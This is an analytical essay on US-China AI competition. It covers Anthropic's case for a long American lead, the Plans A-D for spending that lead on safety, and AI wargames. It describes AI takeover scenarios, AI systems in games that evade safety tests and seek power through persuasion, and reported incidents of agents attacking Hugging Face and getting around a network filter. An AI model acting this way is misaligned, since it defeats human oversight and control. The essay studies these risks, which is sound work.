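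These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would be more careful if China were further behind. Those companies would still be competing with each other. The paper also has no plan for using the lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner at least set aside six months for a possible delay, whereas in Anthropic's good scenario the lead keeps growing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed slowing down in a separate essay in September.

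The table shows how differently Anthropic and *AI 2027* set up their forks.

| | *AI 2027* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Whether to keep using Agent-4 | Whether to tighten controls on chips and distillation |
| **Who decides** | Ten company leaders and officials | Congress and the administration |
| **What the decision changes** | How America uses a two-month lead | Whether the lead is a few months or 12 to 24 |
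| **Main danger** | AI that its developers can't control | Advanced AI in the hands of the Chinese government |

Anthropic's scenario of a US lead and the events of AI 2027 could happen one after the other. With the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's scenario, AI 2027's OpenBrain could have replaced Agent-4, its misaligned model, and kept most of that lead. It could also have ignored the warnings and reached the race ending with a bigger lead. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes a misaligned model, so they can't show which outcome is more likely.

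The two scenarios also leave out much of what China does in *AI 2027*, such as stealing model weights and considering war when it falls behind. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues thought it would provoke sabotage.

### Who would profit

Anthropic would benefit commercially from most of what it recommends. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that the company wants to belittle Chinese models, get Washington to restrict its competitors and win government help with foreign sales. Citing an American benchmarking company, it says Claude costs two to three times as much as comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, which makes cheap Chinese models a commercial threat to Anthropic.

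Anthropic also gives up little by recommending these restrictions, since it already refuses to sell Claude in China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes other American technology companies using the fear of China to argue for policies ranging from export controls to less regulation.

None of this makes the chip figures wrong. CFR and the Institute for Progress, which don't sell AI models, also think chip exports would greatly help China. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to distrust the paper's least supported claims, such as those about the length of the lead and the effect of stopping distillation.

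### Jeffrey Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, published the most detailed reply to the paper about two weeks after it appeared. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he disputes seven of the paper's assumptions.

1. **Transformative AI is about two years away.** Ding has heard people in the field say this since 2017, and asks why Amodei's forecast of 2026–2027 has become 2028. That last complaint is weak, because Anthropic says it expects such AI to have arrived by 2028, which fits the older forecast.
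2. **New abilities spread almost at once.** Anthropic says a government could have a new model's military abilities in the field within weeks. Ding thinks the history of technology points to decades.
3. **China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good.** Ding replies that China is often slow to adopt new technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong providers such as Alibaba.
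4. **There are only two possible futures.** Ding doubts that good Chinese models would entrench repression around the world, just as the internet failed to make every country democratic. He also rejects the idea of separate American and Chinese AI systems, since the American company Perplexity offers its customers a Chinese model.
5. **Beijing would get first use of a Chinese Mythos.** Ding partly accepts this. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a company to tell the government, but it's unclear whom they cover. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.
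6. **Chinese laboratories depend on distillation.** He refers readers to Lambert and says that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books, is a poor messenger. The settlement has no bearing on whether the accusation is true.
7. **A close race makes AI less safe.** Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a theoretical model in which more competitors sometimes reduce the danger. He also warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder.

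Events since May support his objection to having only two scenarios. Washington has restricted remote access to chips, as Anthropic wanted. But it has also approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee's count reported by Reuters. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that Washington has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. This restriction conflicts with the plan to spread American AI abroad.

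Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) raises a related doubt about that plan, criticising the belief in Washington that America can "lock in" its advantage and the assumption that other governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to technology America controls.

### Would a lead in 2028 decide anything?

Ding's most important objection concerns slow diffusion. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he found that more than ten *general-purpose technologies*, which like electricity are useful in almost every part of an economy, took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and supply rather than spectacular weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, national power will depend mostly on how well a country uses it.

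If America gets a new ability 18 months before China but takes 12 years to spread it through its economy, while China takes 10, China finishes six months earlier. Ding thinks America is the faster adopter, so it could stay ahead even without a long lead in models. He also thinks a slower timetable weakens the case for chip controls, because China would have time to build its own chip industry in response.

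China may already be planning for a gap almost exactly as long as the US lead in Anthropic's best case. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy called "fast follow", in which China accepts being one to two years behind in models for about a decade and tries to win on applications.

The best reply to Ding is that AI can do AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals, factories or armies to reorganise. If the model made algorithmic research ten times faster, a year's head start could produce up to a decade of ordinary progress. By the time the rest of the economy caught up, the AI available to it would be far better and could do much of the installation itself.

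Ding acknowledges in one sentence that self-improving AI could be different. He then describes a software product that three OpenAI engineers built without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. He expects such changes to take much longer across a whole economy or army. That's plausible, but the example also shows that a small technical team can adapt quickly, and AI research needs only a few such teams. One reader commented on the article that Ding doesn't take rapid improvement seriously enough.

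Hacking could also spread faster than Ding's history suggests. According to Anthropic, Firefox's makers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding points out that the same work showed many of their systems were already fairly secure. Still, attackers and defenders can use such a model without rebuilding factories or retraining an army.

Comparing organisations that use the same model would help settle the argument. If some gain far more from it than others for years, adoption is the bottleneck and a lead of several months matters less. If nearly everyone benefits soon after each release, getting the model first matters more. For armies, the useful measure is how long a new model takes to reach ordinary units, since a trial with one drone team is weak evidence about the rest.

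The lag between American and Chinese models would help test the reply about research. If American companies' chips are letting AI speed up their research, the seven-month lag should grow, first for models the companies use only internally. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is an early sign of this. The new limits on remote access could also lengthen the lag, so a longer lag in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove that AI was speeding up research.

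## Plans A to D: the lead as time to spend on safety

Anthropic argues for a long lead but doesn't say how America would use it for safety. The AI Futures Project and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, treat the lead as a limited amount of time to spend on safety. Their Plans A to D sort futures by how much political will there is to prevent a disaster, because that largely determines how much time safety researchers get.

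### The four plans

The times in the table come from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). The descriptions follow Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog.

| Plan | Who tries to make AI safe | Time for safety | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The US and Chinese governments | About 10 years | A verified agreement to slow down |
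| **B** | The US government | 1–3 years | No strong agreement; America widens its lead, partly by sabotage |
| **C** | The leading company | 2–9 months | No agreement; the company tries to stay ahead of everyone |
| **D** | A few employees of the leading company | None set aside | An open race |

Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody tries to make AI safe. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports his estimate for Plan D as about 45%.

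Plan A works only if each government is confident that the other isn't secretly training a more powerful model. A government could cheat by hiding chips or by using declared chips for forbidden training. Marsh proposes finding hidden chips with a registry of every advanced chip's owner and location. American intelligence agencies could start one without China's help, because big data centres are easy to spot. To prevent forbidden training, he wants equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies would fight any plan to unplug their chips, but this equipment would let them keep serving customers.

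Under Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and develops the most capable AI it can still control. It then spends the lead having that AI research how to make its successors safe. Marsh worries that such a race could end with America using its AI to impose its will on China, or handing control to AI systems it doesn't yet know are safe. China might see either coming and go to war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production.

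*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a company in Plan C with a lead of one to 12 months:

1. The company keeps improving its AI until it could do both AI research and technical safety research.
2. It then stops making the AI more capable. Weaker systems do less safety work per month, so an earlier pause would get less out of the same lead.
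3. It spends most of the lead making the AI trustworthy and better at safety work.
4. It lets the AI take over the development of its successors. Some of the lead has to remain at this point, because the AI will also need time to proceed carefully.

Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows this plan. A few months is very little time, and the company would have to accept large risks to avoid being overtaken.

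They also describe a case in which the US could slow down and lose almost none of its lead. If American security is bad and China advances mainly by copying American models and ideas, slowing American development also slows China's. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage on its own.

Chip controls are most useful for Plan B. Marsh thinks they could deny China a lot of compute if AGI arrives soon, but he is unsure whether they are good overall. They encourage smuggling, which leaves more hidden chips for inspectors to find under Plan A, and they push China to make its own chips. He would rather let China buy chips with built-in verification. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide written with help from AI, reports that the AI Futures Project's one-page summary of Plan A from September 2026 still recommends enforcing the existing controls.

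### The fuller version in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July scenario, works out Plan A year by year and sketches the alternatives. It adds a Plan C+, in which the US government regulates American companies but doesn't sabotage China. Kokotajlo and colleagues call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

The next table gives Eli Lifland's median estimates for each plan if someone attempts it from early 2029. The last column shows how likely five of the scenario's authors think each plan is. All figures are as Hamamoto reports them.

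| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| **B** | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| **C+** | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| **C** | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| **D** | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds about five weeks of extra time but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Moving from C to C+ adds about five months and raises it by only five points. On these estimates, having a leader who takes the danger seriously matters more than the first few months of extra time. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

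His co-authors disagree widely about the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. If Greenblatt is right, a company with a few months to spare could do a great deal of good by itself, but at 70%, Plan C is a bad bet even with a responsible company in the lead.

### Spending the same lead under Plan A and Plan C

The leading American company can pause only until its nearest rival catches up, and that rival may be another American company. The company's lead may therefore be shorter than the US lead over China.

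Compute figures suggest that this is the case now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. The earlier formula, with every stock of chips tripling each year, converts that ratio into a lead of about two months, and the 7.2 to 1 ratio between American and Chinese compute into a lead of about 11 months. Even the measured Chinese lag of seven months is much longer than two months.

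Suppose America has seven times as much compute as China, and the leading American company is seven months ahead of the best Chinese company and two months ahead of another American one. The leading company wants to keep one month of its lead in reserve.

| Plan | Who slows down | Who could overtake during the pause | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | The leading company | Its American rival | 1 month |
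| **C+** | Every American company | The best Chinese company | 6 months |
| **A** | Both countries | A secret project | Years, if the agreement holds |

Under Plan C, the leading company can't use most of its lead over China for safety work, because its American rival would overtake it first. A domestic rule makes the other five months available without any more chips. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, replacing the suspect model took about three months, which is longer than the company's lead over its American rival in this example but shorter than the country's lead over China.

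Under Plan A, slowing down doesn't use up the lead. If both countries worked at a sixth of their former pace, China would need 42 months to make the same seven months of progress. Researchers could spend those years studying AI of roughly human ability, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a major advantage of Plan A over the shorter plans.

In *AI 2040*, however, the United States doesn't keep such a large advantage. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes four principles of Plan A, one of which is that developers publish how they train their most advanced models so that companies in several countries can reach similar levels. The scenario's governments also divide compute, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. That reduces the American advantage from about 7:1 to 1.75:1. By the formula for a fixed stock of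 chips, the hardware lead shrinks from about 23 months to six and a half.

America's earlier advantage could still matter if the deal collapsed. Each country puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each country also controls kill switches for the other's new chips. If both used them, each would be left mainly with the chips it had before the agreement.

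### Hidden chips and the price of a deal

In *AI 2040*, China accepts an American proposal in 2029. Chipmakers and the owners of large data centres declare their purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while the inspections take place. Within a year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI compute.

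Hamamoto reports that 0.001% of world compute at that point is about 2,800 H100e, so 1% is about 2.8 million, which equals ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025. A secret project of that size could also use the published algorithms while everyone else went slowly. By the scenario's calculations, turning untracked chips into a decisive advantage would take more than ten years. If that is right, the agreement can tolerate some cheating, but it has to produce safe AI before that time runs out.

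Getting both countries to sign may be harder than detecting violations. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, terms Washington would probably refuse. If America kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the deal as containment.

A bigger American lead could make this problem better or worse. Marsh points out that if America wants a deal and China is stalling, a larger lead gives China more reason to agree. But if America is the reluctant side, a larger lead makes racing look safer and a deal less likely, as happens in the race ending of AI 2027.

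America could also begin at home. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested domestic rules that could later become international ones. Hamamoto lists four options:

- a temporary pause on more capable models, including those a company uses only internally
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for transparent safety work (perhaps 25%)
- a limit on how capable a model can be if a company uses it to automate AI research
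- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce

The AI Futures Project expects such rules to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have fewer advanced models to distill and fewer ideas to copy. That is plausible while China depends on American models, but the effect would shrink as China did more of its own research.

### Who spent the lead in 2026

American companies did slow down in 2026, though not to use up a lead over China. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent got around a network filter during training, the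 Press Trust of India reported. The stated reasons for OpenAI's pauses were failures of security and control, with no mention of a lead over China.

The pauses resemble a small version of Plan C. A complete two-week halt would use a quarter of a two-month lead over another American company but only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China. OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, so it probably used up less of its lead. The pause shows that a company will stop briefly after something goes wrong, but it is weak evidence that a company would give up most of its lead because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident.

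Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposes three steps, which the news agency ANI summarised as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Coordinating the pace would take Amodei's proposal beyond Plan C, because no company would have to spend its lead alone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that decisions about pace shouldn't be left to any one company.

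None of Amodei's three steps requires a lead over China. The argument that a lead would let America slow down appears elsewhere, including in Anthropic's case in May for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also proposes extending the lead to allow more time for managing risks. But the lead doesn't seem to have been what made any company slow down.

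President Trump rejected a slowdown. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. He did not cite the lead over China as a reason in either remark. His position rules out Plan A and the binding domestic rules of Plan C+ for now, but companies can still pause voluntarily.

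Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. These arrangements do not commit either country to slow down. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Marsh proposes starting with mutual transparency and checks on each other's large data centres. Both countries could begin this work without giving up any lead, and it would remove much of the guesswork from a later agreement to slow down.

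## Intelligence Rising: a game with chip bans and Taiwan

Plans A to D depend on someone choosing to use a lead to improve safety. Players of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, face that choice when their team is ready to deploy the most powerful system in the game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no team in the 43 games studied delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the option in almost every game. A war over chips can also start in the game, because Taiwan's factories are within reach of the Chinese team.

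### Four teams and two-year rounds

Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived the game after a three-person role-play in 2017 that ended badly. It had no fixed rules until 2019, when Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others began to structure it.

Four teams usually play: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Teams can now also play as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each round represents two years, and a session of about four hours often covers 10 to 14 years, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

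In each round, every team chooses two actions without knowing what the others will do. At least one must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces the rules to players. An action can be almost anything, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a naval blockade. To carry it out, a team draws on its military power, influence, hacking ability or budget. The facilitator rolls dice, counts each 5 or 6 as a success, and tells the players what happens.

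Teams also assign AI researchers to a *technology tree*, a chart of inventions in which each level unlocks the next. It has one lane for language and world-modelling and another for reinforcement learning. An early invention, the general language model, attracts more researchers and lets a team develop automated propaganda, which increases the team's influence. At the fourth level, teams can build either AGI or a collection of narrower AI services with a similar effect on society.

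A team wins if it develops one of these systems safely, or if it keeps one of its four resources three points above everyone else's for a full round. Everyone loses if a team develops such a system without enough safety work, or if the global stability score falls to zero.

### How chips enter the rules

The version in the study includes compute, along with researchers and data, in a general score for AI research capacity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no starting ratio between American and Chinese compute, so the games can't be used to choose between the estimates of the real gap. Players fought over compute so often that the designers later added a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request.

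A blockade of Taiwan lowers the American teams' research capacity. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of the game in which a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project. The table combines that rule with the later rule that a 5 or 6 succeeds and the assumption that one success is enough.

| Dice on the project | Chance of success in a round | Average time to success |
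|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 2.1 years |
| 4 | 80% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 56% | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 33% | 6 years |

A blockade that cut an American project from eight dice to four would delay it by about five months on average. Cutting a Chinese project from two dice to one would delay it by more than two years. The study found that breaks in the chip supply slow AI but don't stop it. This follows partly from the game's rules, because a team with any dice left can still succeed.

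A lead of two or seven months is also hard to represent because it fits inside a single two-year round. Often, more than one team reaches the most advanced AI in the final round. Each team then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and one failure is enough for a bad ending. If each of two systems had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both were safe would be 64%. The game can therefore show why a close race is dangerous, but players can learn little from it about the value of a few extra months.

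### The chip ban in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025, describes a session in Paris that isn't among the 43 games in the study. Gruetzemacher moderated the session, and its 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

About an hour into the session, when the game had reached 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Later breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team spent anything on safety research that round. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

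The American players chose the ban, but the moderator, Gruetzemacher, linked it to an invasion. TIME doesn't mention any threat from the Chinese team before he spoke, and doesn't report how much the odds of an invasion rose or whether one followed. Neither the players' slides nor the study describes a fixed rule that a chip ban makes war more likely. The rules leave the consequences of such actions to the moderator, so the link reflects what Gruetzemacher believed China would do.

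He had some basis for it in earlier games. In about a third of the most recent games in the study, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. At least some of those invasions were the players' own idea, since teams choose their own military actions. But the study doesn't report how many followed an American chip ban. Even if trade were still open, a player might want the factories for their chips or to keep them from the Americans.

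A ban may add less to that second motive than it seems. If Taiwan's factories supplied America with seven units of compute a year and China with one, a blockade that stopped both would remove an American advantage of six units. After a ban, China would already get nothing from Taiwan, so a blockade would remove an advantage of seven, making the military case for it only about a sixth stronger. The ban could matter more if Beijing took it as proof that Washington meant to dominate China.

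Real events give the link little support so far. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and China hasn't invaded Taiwan. Beijing has even kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell, which would be odd if it were ready to fight for access to American chips. However, some restricted chips have reached China despite the controls, and Chinese leaders may not have believed that an American company was close to AGI. In *AI 2027*, they do believe it, and some Chinese officials want action against Taiwan after Washington tightens its controls.

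CNAS (2022) describes an April 2021 game in which 30 participants explored how China could gain control of Taiwan's chip industry short of war. In Paris, the moderator instead raised the prospect of an invasion. The effects of a chip ban in a game depend heavily on which responses the organisers have in mind.

### How the facilitators studied their games

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran them, sometimes together. They filled in a report form after only 17 games and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter, so they had to rely on memory for many of the others.

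Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't run any of the games, led the discussion in which the three facilitators agreed on the questions they would answer: what policymakers should know, which behaviour kept recurring and how their own views had changed. Each facilitator wrote answers separately, and Saeri then led a session in which the three sorted them into groups. The results mostly describe frequency with phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games", and include few exact counts.

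Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups included students, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. The study lists no location in China and no government among the groups that played.

### Races, broken agreements and attacks

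When companies published their research, they almost always raced each other. In most games the governments joined in by funding or backing companies, and in a large minority the two states competed directly.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. Negotiations that began near the end of a game generally failed. The best outcomes came from agreements with strong verification that players had built up over many game years.

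Some players paused AI development before anyone reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The teams that refused to pause already had AGI. If real governments and companies behave the same way, a plan to use a lead for safety would work better with a commitment to pause well before AGI.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop its rival from finishing, often by hacking. Both the American and Chinese sides did this. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, and war never improved the ending. Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted that a country would sabotage a rival's project, as happened in these games. They also hoped that the threat of sabotage would stop governments from racing, but in the games it usually didn't.

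Theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events in the games. One side often led in AI while the other led in hacking, so a late theft could suddenly put the trailing side ahead. The facilitators treat Taiwan as less important. They report that losing its factories set American companies back significantly, but fighting over the island generally didn't decide the game.

### How much the rules explain

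The rules reward racing, because a team wins by being first to a safe system or by building a large advantage in power, and there is no separate prize for winning together. The game also ends soon afterwards, so a losing team has little reason to hold back from a reckless attack in the last round, whereas a real government would have to live with the consequences.

The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected, to make the game more dramatic. By 2024 they thought the faster pace had proved surprisingly accurate. TIME points out that the organisers' belief in imminent and dangerous AI is "baked into the game's rules". Gruetzemacher told TIME he hoped players would leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for a training exercise, but it gives a moderator a reason to emphasise danger.

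The rules also make centralization easier for China. An American government that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or in court. China usually doesn't have to, and its government and company often act as one team. Chinese pooling in these games is not independent evidence for the pooling in *AI 2027*, since both rest on the same assumption.

Players acting for China tended to put AI alignment first, and the facilitators found them at least as careful as the American government teams. Over time the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that let Western countries keep their independence.

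This result may reflect the players and the rules more than the views of officials in Beijing. Many players came from groups already worried about AI risk, and all the conference games were held at meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes that risk very seriously. That could explain why the Chinese teams were careful, but not why they were more consistent than the American teams, whose players came from the same groups. The rules explain this difference better. The American team faces an election every two rounds, and a new president often abandons earlier agreements. The Chinese team has no elections and more control over its company.

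Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede much of this. Their players came mainly from Europe and North America and were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. Even American players struggled to switch between playing Democratic and Republican presidents. This weakens another of the study's findings, that replacing a Democratic president with a Republican one usually damages cooperation.

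They also acknowledge that the same three people designed, ran and analysed the game, and that these three were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The three were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes, so their impressions weren't independent. They ruled differently on some questions, such as how safe an advanced system was, which makes their games harder to compare.

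The study had no control condition, so it can't show what caused any of these outcomes. To test the claim about chip bans, organisers could randomly assign groups to start with or without a ban, and facilitators would have to avoid suggesting an invasion to either group. If China invaded in a third of the games without a ban and two-thirds of the games with one, researchers would need about 70 games to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards. These facilitators ran 43 games in almost four years.

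Even a smaller set of games run by other organisers would be useful, because it could show which results depend on these three facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask for such games, and for games with players from other parts of the world.

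## Tabletop exercises by the AI Futures Project and RAND

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, and it still offers to run them for other groups. These exercises can cover a much shorter period than Intelligence Rising, in which one round represents two years. One game began about nine months before superintelligence, so a two-month lead was more than a fifth of the remaining time. RAND's most common exercise is a two-hour session in which players act as American officials responding to a crisis.

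### How the AI Futures exercise works

In the AI Futures Project's game, players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, the safety community and Europe. Another player acts for the AI systems and draws their goals at random from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. If the AIs are misaligned, this player thinks up ways for them to win, whereas in Intelligence Rising a dice roll determines whether a finished system is safe.

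Compute determines how many AI workers each side has. At the start of one game, 20% of the world's AI workers were running in the leading American company's data centres, which matches the share of compute that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain in August 2027. Facilitators update the projects' research multipliers during the game. Players can change the balance by merging companies, tightening chip controls, stealing weights, striking data centres or making a deal.

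The table shows what these moves would do if a game began with *AI 2027*'s figures for August 2027, when OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10%.

| Move | OpenBrain's compute relative to DeepCent's | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2 to 1 | Nothing |
| **Washington merges the American companies** | 5 to 1 | One project controls half of the world's compute |
| **China gets no new chips while the world's stock doubles** | 4 to 1 | China has more reason to act against Taiwan |
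| **China steals OpenBrain's best model** | 2 to 1 | The two models are equally good for a while |
| **China destroys half of OpenBrain's data centres** | 1 to 1 | The two countries may go to war |
| **Both sides agree to slow down** | 2 to 1 | The ratio matters less while both comply |

Facilitators then have to decide how much a change in chips affects research speed. According to the estimates behind *AI 2027*, a project that loses half its chips keeps 50–61% of its speed. Destroying half of OpenBrain's data centres would therefore cut its multiplier from 25 to about 13–15, still above DeepCent's 10. The strike would fail to put the Chinese players ahead because of the conversion rule the organisers chose.

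According to a resource page from SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, more than 200 people have taken part, including experts and policymakers. If that figure covers the same 25 games, it works out to about eight people per game. *AI 2027* lists wargames as one of its sources, along with trends, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Because it mixes these sources, it is hard to tell which events in the scenario came from a game, so accounts of single games are more informative.

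### Two games with opposite endings

One player described two of the games. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American government led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. That government was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expected a real one to be.

In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and this time the AI systems won easily.

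China could lead the United States on safety, put all its resources into closing the compute gap, and still be in a difficult position. Nine months was too short to make many chips. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would produce about 660,000 H100 equivalents in that time, or 1.5% of a world stock of 43 million.

The AI in this game sought power within some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. Everyone with any influence came to need AI advisers, and the AI systems used conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. The player concluded that an AI could take over by persuasion before it became superhumanly persuasive, for instance by influencing the people who write the rules for its behaviour. The player wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones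 in these games.

For part of the game, the leading American company didn't release its best model to the public. That model had nearly half of the world's compute and was far ahead of the others. In another phase, the public could use the most advanced models, but this didn't change the outcome much.

A reader of the player's account objected that real AI systems would have thousands or millions of different goals, because each copy follows its users' instructions. The reply was that nearly all the copies working for one company would have much the same instructions. In this game, the five largest groups of AI systems controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people.

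The *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before anyone asks it a question, became important during a power struggle inside an American AI company. The AI systems gave it great weight because they partly followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whoever physically controlled the computers could write it. Merging companies to widen the lead over China would make such a struggle matter more, because the winner would control far more AI workers.

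### Why China had so little to offer

The player attributed China's weak position to America's advantage in compute and international influence. If talks failed, the American side expected to win the race and was willing to accept some risk of an AI takeover. In the Plan A game, China was therefore happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the other game, China had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't care about the risk.

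A simple bargaining model shows how compute and beliefs about risk interact. Suppose a safe future is worth 100 points, which the two countries can divide by agreement. If they race instead, there is a 30% chance that AI takes over and both get nothing. If AI doesn't take over, they divide the 100 points according to their strength. China believes the 30% figure, but America may not.

| America's share if it races and humans keep control | America's view of takeover risk | America's minimum in a deal | China's minimum | Left to bargain over |
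|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90 points** | 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| **90 points** | None | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| **50 points** | 30% | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| **50 points** | None | 50 | 35 | 15 |

If both countries take the danger seriously, a deal is worth 30 points more than a race, regardless of how many chips each has. Compute affects only how they divide the benefits. If America ignores the danger, a large compute advantage leaves almost nothing to bargain over. A small drawback, such as the embarrassment of letting in Chinese inspectors, could then prevent an agreement.

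This fits the two games fairly well, since the American government's attitude to risk and the chance of a deal both changed between them. But the organisers of the Plan A game assigned the American government its attitude at the start, so the game couldn't show whether the real government would ever adopt it.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agreed that China's position was rough. He thought its players could have been bolder, and wanted to see whether China could win by pressing harder for an early deal. In the model, an early offer would help if America were still unsure of winning, because the minimum America would accept would be closer to 50 than to 90. A game that starts nine months before superintelligence leaves little time for an early offer.

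### When missiles hit the data centres

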